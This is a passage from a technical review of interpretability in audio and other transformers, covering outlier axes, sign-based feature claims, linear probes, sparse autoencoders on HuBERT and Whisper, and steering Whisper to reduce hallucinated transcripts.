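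The original Whisper also has attention heads that do almost nothing. In one decoder layer, a head put most of its weight on the token that marks the task as transcription. That token's value vector was small, so the head's output was small too. Wagner and colleagues gave the student models a learned gate that can switch off attention output directly, and outliers became smaller and less concentrated.

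| Encoder layers in the student | Average kurtosis without the gate | Average kurtosis with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 105.4 | 42.8 |
| 16 | 48.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 28.6 | 20.7 |

The gate mattered most after *quantisation*, which stores numbers in fewer bits. When a few values are huge, the available levels must cover a wide range, which leaves few levels for the other values. On one set of parliamentary speeches, 8-bit storage raised the 24-layer student's word error rate from 13.7% to 21.7% without the gate, and from 12.6% to 13.9% with it.

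Kurtosis stayed well above 3 even with the gate, which is expected if idle attention heads are only part of the cause. But the students inherited weights from Whisper and were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the inherited weights from that of the optimizer. The measurements also cover only what attention writes to the stream, not the stream itself. If the kurtosis pools many time steps, it can exceed 3 just because some steps have longer vectors than others. The concentration of outliers in two coordinates is therefore better evidence than the kurtosis that the axes are special.

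Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that Whisper isn't an isolated case. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers in three families of image encoders grow with the scale and duration of pre-training. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found massive activations in multimodal language models at audio-visual tokens with little meaning.

The same check on the AST, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 would need only saved activations and a few random rotations. In HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, high kurtosis wouldn't show that Adam was the cause, because their normalisation appears to scale each coordinate of the stream separately. The AST would be a better test of Adam's effect, since its architecture leaves the axes arbitrary.

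### Sound categories in the signs of coordinates

Nalagatla makes a much stronger claim about the AST in *Bag of Dims*. In this account, each coordinate of a transformer's residual stream acts independently, with its sign encoding meaning and its size encoding confidence. A feature would then be a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of signs, which researchers could read without looking for other directions.

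Nalagatla played the AST all 2,000 clips of ESC-50, a collection with 50 categories of everyday sound, and averaged the final layer's vectors over each clip. Each coordinate then received a score for each category:

score = ½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ is the share of the category's clips for which the coordinate is positive, and p₂ is the share of comparison clips. A score of 0.5 means that the sign is uninformative, and 1 means that it separates the category perfectly. For all 50 categories, at least one of the 768 coordinates scored above 0.70, and for 47 it scored above 0.80. The best score was 0.97, for trains.

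These scores show that single coordinates contain information about sounds, but not that coordinates are the right units, because a distributed code also puts some information in every coordinate. Suppose the rooster clips form a tight cluster in an arbitrary direction. On a typical coordinate, the whole cluster will fall on one side of zero. If that side is positive and half of the other clips are also positive, the score is ½ + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, which passes the 0.70 mark even though the coordinate has no special connection to roosters.

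A score of 0.97 is harder to reach, since it requires a gap of 94 percentage points. An arbitrary axis can still reach it if the coordinate is negative for most sounds and positive for one cluster, and each category has 768 coordinates on which this could happen. The number of coordinates scoring above 0.70 also suggests a distributed code. Roosters had 117, trains 69 and dogs 44, whereas a dedicated rooster detector would need only one coordinate.

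Nalagatla also compared whole patterns of signs, with the clips divided into five broad groups of sounds. For 97% of clips, the clip with the most similar pattern came from the same group. Random axes should do well on this test too. Two vectors separated by an angle θ differ in sign, on average, on a fraction θ/180° of randomly chosen axes, so vectors 60 degrees apart differ on about a third of them and perpendicular vectors on about half. With 768 axes, chance changes these fractions by only about two percentage points, so the number of matching signs gives a good estimate of the angle between two clips' vectors in almost any basis.

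The other arguments in the paper have similar problems:

- **Trained classifiers.** A logistic regression separated the AST's categories as well as a small neural network did. Nalagatla concludes that combining coordinates adds nothing. But logistic regression already combines all the coordinates and can learn any direction, so the comparison tests for nonlinear structure, not for alignment with the axes.
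- **Independence.** In the language models, the sign of one coordinate said almost nothing about the sign of another. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of arbitrary axes can be nearly independent as well.
- **Interventions.** Reversing a concept's signs in language models made its words less likely, and reversing unrelated coordinates had little effect. However, reversing a single sign did nothing, and the effect appeared only once about 200 to 500 coordinates changed together. This is what one would expect if the concept lay along a direction spread over many axes.

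In a toy experiment, Nalagatla rebuilt the compression network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and recovered 23 of 24 features from the signs of 20 hidden activations. The architecture gives that hidden layer no privileged basis, so signs can evidently reveal features without one. This result may be the best argument against the paper's interpretation.

None of the paper's controls rotates the axes. Random categories test whether the real categories matter, and untrained language models test whether training matters. The paper doesn't compare the AST numerically with an untrained copy. It is also inconsistent about whether the AST was trained only on AudioSet or also on ESC-50. Training on ESC-50 would make the high scores less surprising.

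The rotation test proposed earlier for the AST's residual stream would provide the missing control. Here it would compare each category's best score on the stored axes with its best scores on many rotated ones, using a separate threshold for each axis.

If coordinates acted as permanent switches, a coordinate that identified animals in one layer should usually identify them in later layers too, because the residual stream carries each coordinate forward. In the language models, however, the coordinates that identified a category in one layer overlapped with those in distant layers no more than expected by chance, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with switches.

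### Axes in separately trained networks

If the stored axes had a natural meaning, separate training runs might learn the same ones, apart from their order. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* tested this in convolutional image networks, whose activation functions do privilege the axes. For each pair of networks, the study found the best one-to-one match between their channels and measured the correlation between matched channels. This correlation barely changed when the networks were made 32 times as wide. At most widths, it was lower for trained pairs than for untrained pairs, perhaps because channels in untrained networks compute simpler and more similar things.

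Each network still depends on its own axes. In the study's rotation experiment, retraining the later layers left accuracy about as low as if the rotated layers had never been trained.

In transformers, the difference between training runs seems to be a rotation of the residual stream. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. For each comparison, McCann found the rotation that best maps one run's activations onto the other's. Sparse autoencoders trained on one run failed on another until McCann applied this rotation.

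McCann reports that R looks completely random. Its distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, where a random rotation should give √(2 × 512) = 32, and its rotation angles also matched those of random rotations. But a random reordering of the coordinates would look almost the same on both measures. Such a reordering moves nearly every axis to a perpendicular one, which gives a distance of about 31.97.

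The distance from R to the nearest reordering would be zero if the runs shared their axes. It was 29.6, only about 7% less than the distance to the identity, and McCann attributes the difference to searching for the best match in a random matrix. So these runs don't appear to share a basis, even if their axes are reordered.

This is compatible with outlier dimensions. McCann subtracted the average from the activations before fitting the rotation, which removes any constant shift in a coordinate. If outliers are mostly constant shifts, the fit mostly reflects the rest of the stream, where Adam may have had little effect on the orientation of features.

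*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found similar freedom in language models with 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers, the same dimensions as the AST. After Oskin aligned two runs by their output directions, the runs represented concepts in nearly perpendicular directions. Another 25 runs, with 13 different fixed rotations inserted partway through the network, reached the same average quality. Oskin also chose a random basis in advance and trained the model to adopt it. The averages leave out runs that failed to train properly, including four of the nine ordinary runs.

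The output is an exception to this freedom, because the final matrix has a definite direction for each possible answer. Guda finds that the direction of a language model's predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the residual stream varies most. After setting aside the predicted token's direction, Guda scrambled the directions of greatest variation, and the model's text changed after about one token on average. Scrambling random directions changed it after about 23. An AST's classifier also has one direction for each sound class, but these directions need not lie along stored coordinates.

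Separately trained networks can have more similar axes if they share early blocks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* describes copying the first blocks of one trained network into another, freezing them, and training the remaining blocks from a new random start. In ConvNeXts and vision transformers, freezing two blocks was enough to raise agreement between the two networks' axes significantly. A given coordinate may therefore play much the same role in two speech recognisers fine-tuned from the same Whisper checkpoint, but probably not in two models pre-trained from different random starts.

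## Features as learned directions in audio transformers, compared with neurons

If the coordinates of a residual stream are mostly arbitrary, researchers need a way to find meaningful directions that doesn't depend on those coordinates. Audio researchers mainly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear probe finds the direction for a property that somebody has already named and labelled. An SAE finds directions without labels, and researchers name them afterwards.

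### Probes for named properties

A *linear probe* is a classifier that reads a single direction. Given activation vectors with labels such as "voiced" and "unvoiced", training looks for a weight vector w and a constant b that make

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

close to 1 for the first kind and close to 0 for the second. A simpler version only subtracts averages:

v = (mean of x with the property) − (mean of x without it).

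In the layer where barks lie along (0.71, 0.71) and whistles along (−0.71, 0.71), two clips contain a bark of strength 3, and one of them also has a whistle of strength 1. Of two other clips without a bark, one is silent and one has a whistle of strength 1. The averages for the clips with and without barks are (1.77, 2.47) and (−0.35, 0.35). Their difference is (2.12, 2.12), which lies exactly along the bark direction because whistles are equally common in both groups. If both bark clips had the whistle and neither of the others did, the difference would be (1.41, 2.83), about 18 degrees from the bark direction.

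Neither version depends on the axes in which the activations are stored. Rotating both the activation vectors and the direction by R leaves the projections unchanged. A probe therefore works as well in a residual stream as anywhere else, and its success is not evidence of whether the axes are privileged.

Speech researchers have found many properties this way. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied self-supervised speech models across 96 languages and found linear directions for phonological features. Subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] gives a voicing direction. Adding it to [p] produces [b], and scaling it varies the degree of voicing continuously. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) calculates such directions by taking differences of means in the last layer of WavLM-large. It represents each phone by its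 central frame because the arithmetic is less reliable with averages over the whole phone.

Some properties take more than one direction to represent. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to locate two nearly perpendicular subspaces, one for speakers and one for phones. Projecting out the speaker subspace removed most speaker information and made phones easier to tell apart, both within and across speakers.

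The angle alone is weak evidence. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using 35 directions each for phones and speakers in a 768-dimensional space. Two arbitrary subspaces of that size would also be nearly perpendicular, since removing one would remove on average only 35/768, or about 4.6%, of the variance in the other. The improvement in phone discrimination is harder to get by chance. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) extends the finding of orthogonal subspaces to neighbouring phones, and suggests that phonological, speaker and acoustic information might occupy separate subspaces.

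### Sparse autoencoders for unnamed properties

An SAE converts an activation vector x into a longer list f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt vector. The function σ may be a ReLU, in which case training usually minimises

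‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where λ sets the price of using many entries. Alternatively, σ keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the first term alone.

The earlier example of superposition had barks, breaking glass and church bells in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE with three entries has learned these directions, with the same numbers in its encoder and decoder, a ReLU and no constant terms:

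| Sound | Activation vector | Before the ReLU | SAE entries | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark, strength 3 | (3, 0) | (3, −1.5, −1.5) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Breaking glass, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Church bell, strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| Bark 3 with glass 2 | (2, 1.73) | (2, 0.5, −2.5) | (2, 0.5, 0) | (1.75, 0.43) |

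The first stored coordinate is −1 for both glass and bells, so it can't distinguish them, but each has its own SAE entry. In the last row, the two sounds interfere, as in the earlier example. The glass entry is 0.5 instead of 2, and the rebuilt vector leaves out most of the glass sound, so an SAE also relies on features being sparse.

An SAE doesn't depend on the axes in which the activations are stored. If the activations are rotated by R, an encoder W_enc R⁻¹ and a decoder rotated by R give the same latent entries and the same reconstruction error. The SAE does create a privileged basis for its latent entries, even if the activation space had none, because the ReLU and the penalty on absolute values both single out the latent axes. Selecting the k largest entries also singles out these axes. It isn't strictly elementwise, because it compares entries, but it doesn't generally commute with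 rotations.

The three claims about a layer can therefore also be made about the SAE. Its basis is privileged by construction, and the pressure for sparsity encourages features to align with single entries. Researchers still have to test whether features do align this way and whether people can interpret the entries.

### SAEs on HuBERT and Whisper

In *AudioSAE*, the largest such test in speech, Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each 768-dimensional encoder layer of HuBERT Base and Whisper Small. Each SAE has 6,144 entries, eight times the layer width, and keeps an average of 50 per frame. Training used just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

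They first asked whether a second SAE, trained from a different random seed, would learn the same features. Two features match if the frames that activate both make up more than half of the frames that activate either. The abstract gives a figure of over 50%, but the result varies a lot by layer. These are the counts for HuBERT on read speech:

| HuBERT layer | Features that recur with another seed | Share of 6,144 | Features with a match in Whisper |
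|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% | 50 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% | 95 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% | 65 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% | 125 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% | 180 |

On a collection of everyday sounds, the share stays below half at all five layers. The shares may understate the agreement because some entries never activate and so can't match anything. Aparin and colleagues tabulate the seed test only for HuBERT.

At most 3% of HuBERT's features have a match in Whisper. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The matching criterion is also strict, since two features that are each active in 100 frames must share at least 67 of them. A feature for a whole vowel wouldn't match one for its first half, so the two models could represent much the same sounds but divide them differently.

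The next test used recordings of five people pronouncing letters to see whether removing features could erase one vowel without harming the others. Removing 1,152 features, about 19%, almost entirely erased the letter "A". Recognition of the other vowels held up until more than 27% were removed. The 27% figure is therefore the threshold for harming other vowels, although the abstract presents 19–27% as the share needed to erase a concept.

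The effect is selective but also widely distributed. More features were removed than the layer has dimensions, so a spoken letter doesn't align with a single SAE feature. Aparin and colleagues note that in SAEs for text models, removing only tens of features can erase a concept such as gender. Classification showed the same redundancy. Between 10 and 150 features were enough to identify a speaker's gender or separate clean from noisy speech, but removing information about a trait such as accent took about 2,000.

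One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6 (an average of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). Both Whisper and HuBERT had features for laughter, but neither had a reliable one for breathing or animal sounds. For phonemes, the researchers labelled a feature if one phoneme accounted for more than half of its active frames, and counted a frame as correct if any active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This rule is lenient, since about 72% of frames would pass if 50 active features all had random labels from a set of 40 phonemes.

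They also described features automatically, using a captioning model and a language model, much as Wu and colleagues did for units. This identified sounds that the datasets' labels didn't include, such as ringing alarms. It worked less well for speech, describing a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences for recordings of traffic or wind. Aparin and colleagues tried to prevent this by *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. They picked the 100 SAE features that best predicted false speech detections and pushed each in the opposite direction. Averaged over three collections of non-speech, the false detection rate fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated false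 detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

In a follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) compare SAEs with plain directions. They count a non-speech clip as a hallucination if it gets past Whisper's own filters for speech. They trained logistic regressions to predict this, once from the residual stream and once from the SAE entries, and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random hallucinating clip ranks above a random harmless one. The two detected hallucinations about equally well. Averaged over layers, the AUC was 0.76 for the stream and 0.74 for the SAE in Whisper Small, and 0.77 and 0.80 in the large model.

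Steering gave a much bigger difference. The plain direction was a difference of means between harmless and hallucinating clips.

| Model and method | Non-speech accepted as speech | Word errors, English | Character errors, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, difference of means in the last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| Small, difference of means in three layers | 40.6% | 5.0% | 62.4% |
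| Small, 25 SAE entries in the last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Large, unchanged | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large, difference of means in the last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Large, 10 SAE entries in the last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

SAEs look clearly better for English, but the SAE versions do serious damage for Mandarin, perhaps because the SAEs' training data contained no Chinese speech.

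The formula for the intervention puts the result in a different light. With s as the list of signs for the chosen entries, m as the typical size of each entry and α as the strength, the method replaces f with f + α(s ⊙ m). The decoder is linear, so the output is

x̂ + αW_dec(s ⊙ m).

The second term is the same for every frame of every recording, so SAE steering also adds one fixed vector to the stream, apart from the error in rebuilding x. The two methods in the experiment differ in more than the SAE, because one chooses its vector using averages and the other uses a classifier's largest weights. A closer comparison would steer the stream along the direction of a logistic regression trained on the stream itself, with a vector of the same length.

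Units that the architecture fixes also did well. An earlier method called Calm-Whisper switched off a few attention heads in the large model's decoder, which cut the share of accepted clips in a collection of city sounds from 96.0% to 24.1%. SAE steering cut it to 30.7% when applied to one layer and 19.9% when applied to two.

### Codecs and music models

SAEs don't suit every audio representation. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, which compresses audio into a compact code, but left it out because its latent vectors weren't sparse enough. The number of SAE features that ever activated was close to the number of dimensions in the original vector, so the SAE hadn't separated the representation into a much larger set of features.

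EnCodec's encoder is largely convolutional, but in the usual design it ends in a linear convolution, and the quantiser that follows compares distances. Its latent axes are therefore arbitrary, like those of the linear embeddings described earlier.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on the latents of audio autoencoders and linked the SAE features to acoustic concepts. This suggests the failure with EnCodec isn't general. However, the paper warns that audio is denser than text, and that current audio models can't describe SAE features as well as language models describe features of text.

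Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music. Their SAEs apply a ReLU and then keep only the k largest entries, and both operations privilege the new basis.

### Learned directions against channels in image networks

Neurons should do best in convolutional networks with ReLUs, so these networks are a hard test for learned directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran this test with human participants in three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people and analysed the responses of the 392 who passed their checks.

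In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing gives 50%. Some people saw images for single neurons and others saw images for learned directions. To get a direction to pair with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and factorised the layer's activations on them:

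A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D.

The columns of D are directions and Z holds their strengths. The researchers learned ten directions and kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrast images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrast images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

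People can succeed without noticing what the unit responds to if all the strongly activating images show fish and all the others show dogs. The second experiment used better-matched images to prevent this, and the gap in ResNet50 grew. In both networks, accuracy increased with depth for learned directions, but not significantly for neurons.

This counts against the idea that a ReLU makes single neurons the best thing to read, but not against the symmetry account's claim that the ReLU privileges their axes, or the claim that features lean towards them. The factorisation itself uses those axes, since it works only because ReLU outputs are never negative, which isn't true of a rotated copy of the layer.

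Colin and colleagues also measured how far each direction d is concentrated on a few of the layer's p neurons:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖d‖₂ is the length. A single neuron gives 1 and an equal mixture of all of them gives 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 channels, those scores correspond to an equal mixture of roughly 195 and 166 neurons. A direction with normally distributed entries would score about 0.21. The learned directions are therefore closer to the axes than arbitrary ones, but a long way from single neurons. How much of that closeness comes from the network is hard to know, because this kind of factorisation tends to produce sparse directions anyway.

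They read ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. The score could also be lower because the network's features are at an angle to the axes, as in the 45-degree example.

The comparison has several limitations. It includes no random directions, so it can't show how much better than chance the neuron axes are. It relies on top-activating images, which can make a direction that responds to several features seem to respond to only one. Each learned direction was fitted to images from the same set later used to illustrate it, an advantage the neurons didn't have. At least some of the ResNet50 units come from inside the residual blocks, where Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation didn't reduce interpretability. VGG16 is the cleaner case because it is a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs, and its gap of 4.4 points is half that of ResNet50 under the same protocol.

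### Feed-forward neurons as a sparse basis

Evidence from language models is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is".

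To test a circuit C, they fixed every other unit at its average activation and measured the model's preference m for the correct verb. The score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all units fixed. If the full model's preference is 4, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.

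Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. With a better method for ranking units, circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, making them as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Researchers had earlier concluded that SAE circuits were far sparser than neuron circuits, but the "neurons" they tested were the output coordinates.

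Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because an elementwise nonlinearity privileges their basis, while the output has no privileged basis. Each active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, so its effect spreads over nearly every output coordinate. If agreement depends on 200 neurons, a circuit of output coordinates must include thousands of coordinates to preserve what those neurons contribute.

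We would expect this result from the symmetry account, and it is the closest thing to a confirmation of that account in transformers. However, it compares neurons with outputs, which are different vectors at different points in the layer, so it isn't a rotation test. A direct test would rotate the neuron activations, apply the inverse rotation before the output matrix, and check whether circuits of rotated units grow to the size of the output circuits.

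Nonlinearities privilege both the neuron basis and the SAE feature basis, so the account doesn't predict which gives sparser circuits. That depends on how well the features fit each basis. A sparse circuit is also not necessarily readable. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. But changing the strength of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples.

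Results from vision transformers seem to conflict with this. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people rated SAE features higher than raw neurons in every layer, without knowing which was which. Circuits of features were also more faithful than circuits of neurons (94% compared with 61% in a standard vision transformer). But the SAEs were applied to the residual stream, and the neurons they replaced were probably the stream's coordinates. If so, the features were compared with units whose axes are arbitrary, and feed-forward neurons might have done much better.

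| Study | What counts as a neuron | Privileged axes? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Channels followed by a ReLU | Yes | Learned directions better by 4 to 9 points |
| Arora and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Yes | About as sparse as SAE features |
| Arora and colleagues | Outputs of the feed-forward layer | No | Circuits about 100 times larger than with neurons |
| Kim, Kim and colleagues | Probably residual stream coordinates | No | SAE features much better |

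The pattern fits the symmetry account reasonably well. Learned directions do much better than neurons where the axes are arbitrary, and only slightly better or no better where a nonlinearity privileges the axes. Four results with different tasks and scores can't establish the account.

### Objections to SAEs

SAE features depend on the random seed, which makes it harder to argue that they are the model's real parts. In HuBERT's first layer, two SAEs trained with different seeds share only 7% of their features. A logistic regression probe with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so it gives the same answer every time. Thousands of SAE features do recur across seeds in the later layers. But recurrence shows only that SAE training finds a feature reliably, not that the feature is a real part of the model, because two SAEs built on the same assumptions could make the same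 mistake.

A second objection is that SAEs often do no better than probes. Aparin and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found no advantage for SAE features over linear probes on several classification tasks. The AUC scores for Whisper's hallucinations are consistent with this finding. In reply, Aparin and colleagues list text studies where SAEs did help, for example in choosing training data and detecting AI-generated text. The stronger reply is that classification favors probes because the labels already exist. A probe would not have found the feature for ringing alarms in a dataset without a label for them.

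Arora and colleagues describe problems with SAE features that neurons don't have. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the error has no interpretation. In the large Whisper model, inserting an SAE without steering raised the English word error rate from 2.1% to 6.6% on average over the layers. Researchers can easily avoid this error when steering by adding the intervention, which amounts to a fixed vector, directly to the original activation, but the error remains when they use the SAE to describe the model. Features can also *split*, so that several narrow ones replace a broad one, or undergo *absorption*, where a broad feature stays silent because a narrower one has taken over some of its cases.

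Colin and colleagues add that SAEs can learn directions with negative entries, even though activations taken straight after a ReLU can't point in those directions because they are never negative. This limit doesn't apply to a residual stream, where negative values are normal.

### Neurons and SAE features in Whisper

None of the audio studies above scores single neurons and SAE features on the same task. The hallucination study comes closest, but its classifiers take the whole residual stream as input. Two informal studies of Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, looked at both neurons and features but didn't score them.

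Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, played 10,000 two-second clips to the model and listened to those that activated each unit most. Of the first 50 feed-forward neurons in one encoder layer, 40 received a label, usually a speech sound such as "m" or "sh". Reid trained an SAE on the residual stream, reasoning that the stream has no privileged basis, and found features for similar sounds. Both sets seemed highly interpretable, but Reid did not use blind ratings or compare them with random directions. Some neurons also looked less specific at lower activations. For example, one that seemed to detect a single sound responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different activation levels.

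Sadov (2024), in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, repeated this and found the mixture less troubling because the sounds are fairly similar. Sadov was more bothered that the strongest *negative* activations of the "m" neuron also fell on "m" sounds, and that negative values often appeared just before and after a strong positive peak in another neuron. Sadov took the second pattern as evidence that that neuron doesn't encode its feature linearly.

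The shape of GELU may explain both. GELU is close to zero for very negative inputs, dips to −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, and then rises. If a neuron's input climbs from −3 to 2 and falls back as a sound passes, the output goes from about 0 to −0.17 to 1.95, then back to −0.17 and 0. The dips occur at the edges of the sound. Sadov reports values of −0.17 to −0.15 around the peaks, which are at or near GELU's minimum.

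Sadov also trained an SAE with only 200 entries, fewer than the 384 numbers in Whisper Tiny's stream and so too few to separate features in superposition. Its entries mostly responded to groups of similar phonemes. One responded to "th", and turning it down removed "th" from several places in a transcript. Sadov did not run a matching test on a "th" neuron.

A proper comparison could be done in a single layer of Whisper Small. It would measure how well single units detect each phoneme in new recordings, using the layer's 3,072 neurons, the features of an SAE trained on the neurons' values just after the GELU, and the coordinates of random rotations of those values. An SAE with 6,144 features has twice as many chances as the neurons to match a phoneme by luck, so the comparison should use the same number of candidate units from each method. Comparing a second SAE, trained on the residual stream,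 with the stream's own coordinates would show whether learned directions have a larger advantage where the axes are arbitrary.
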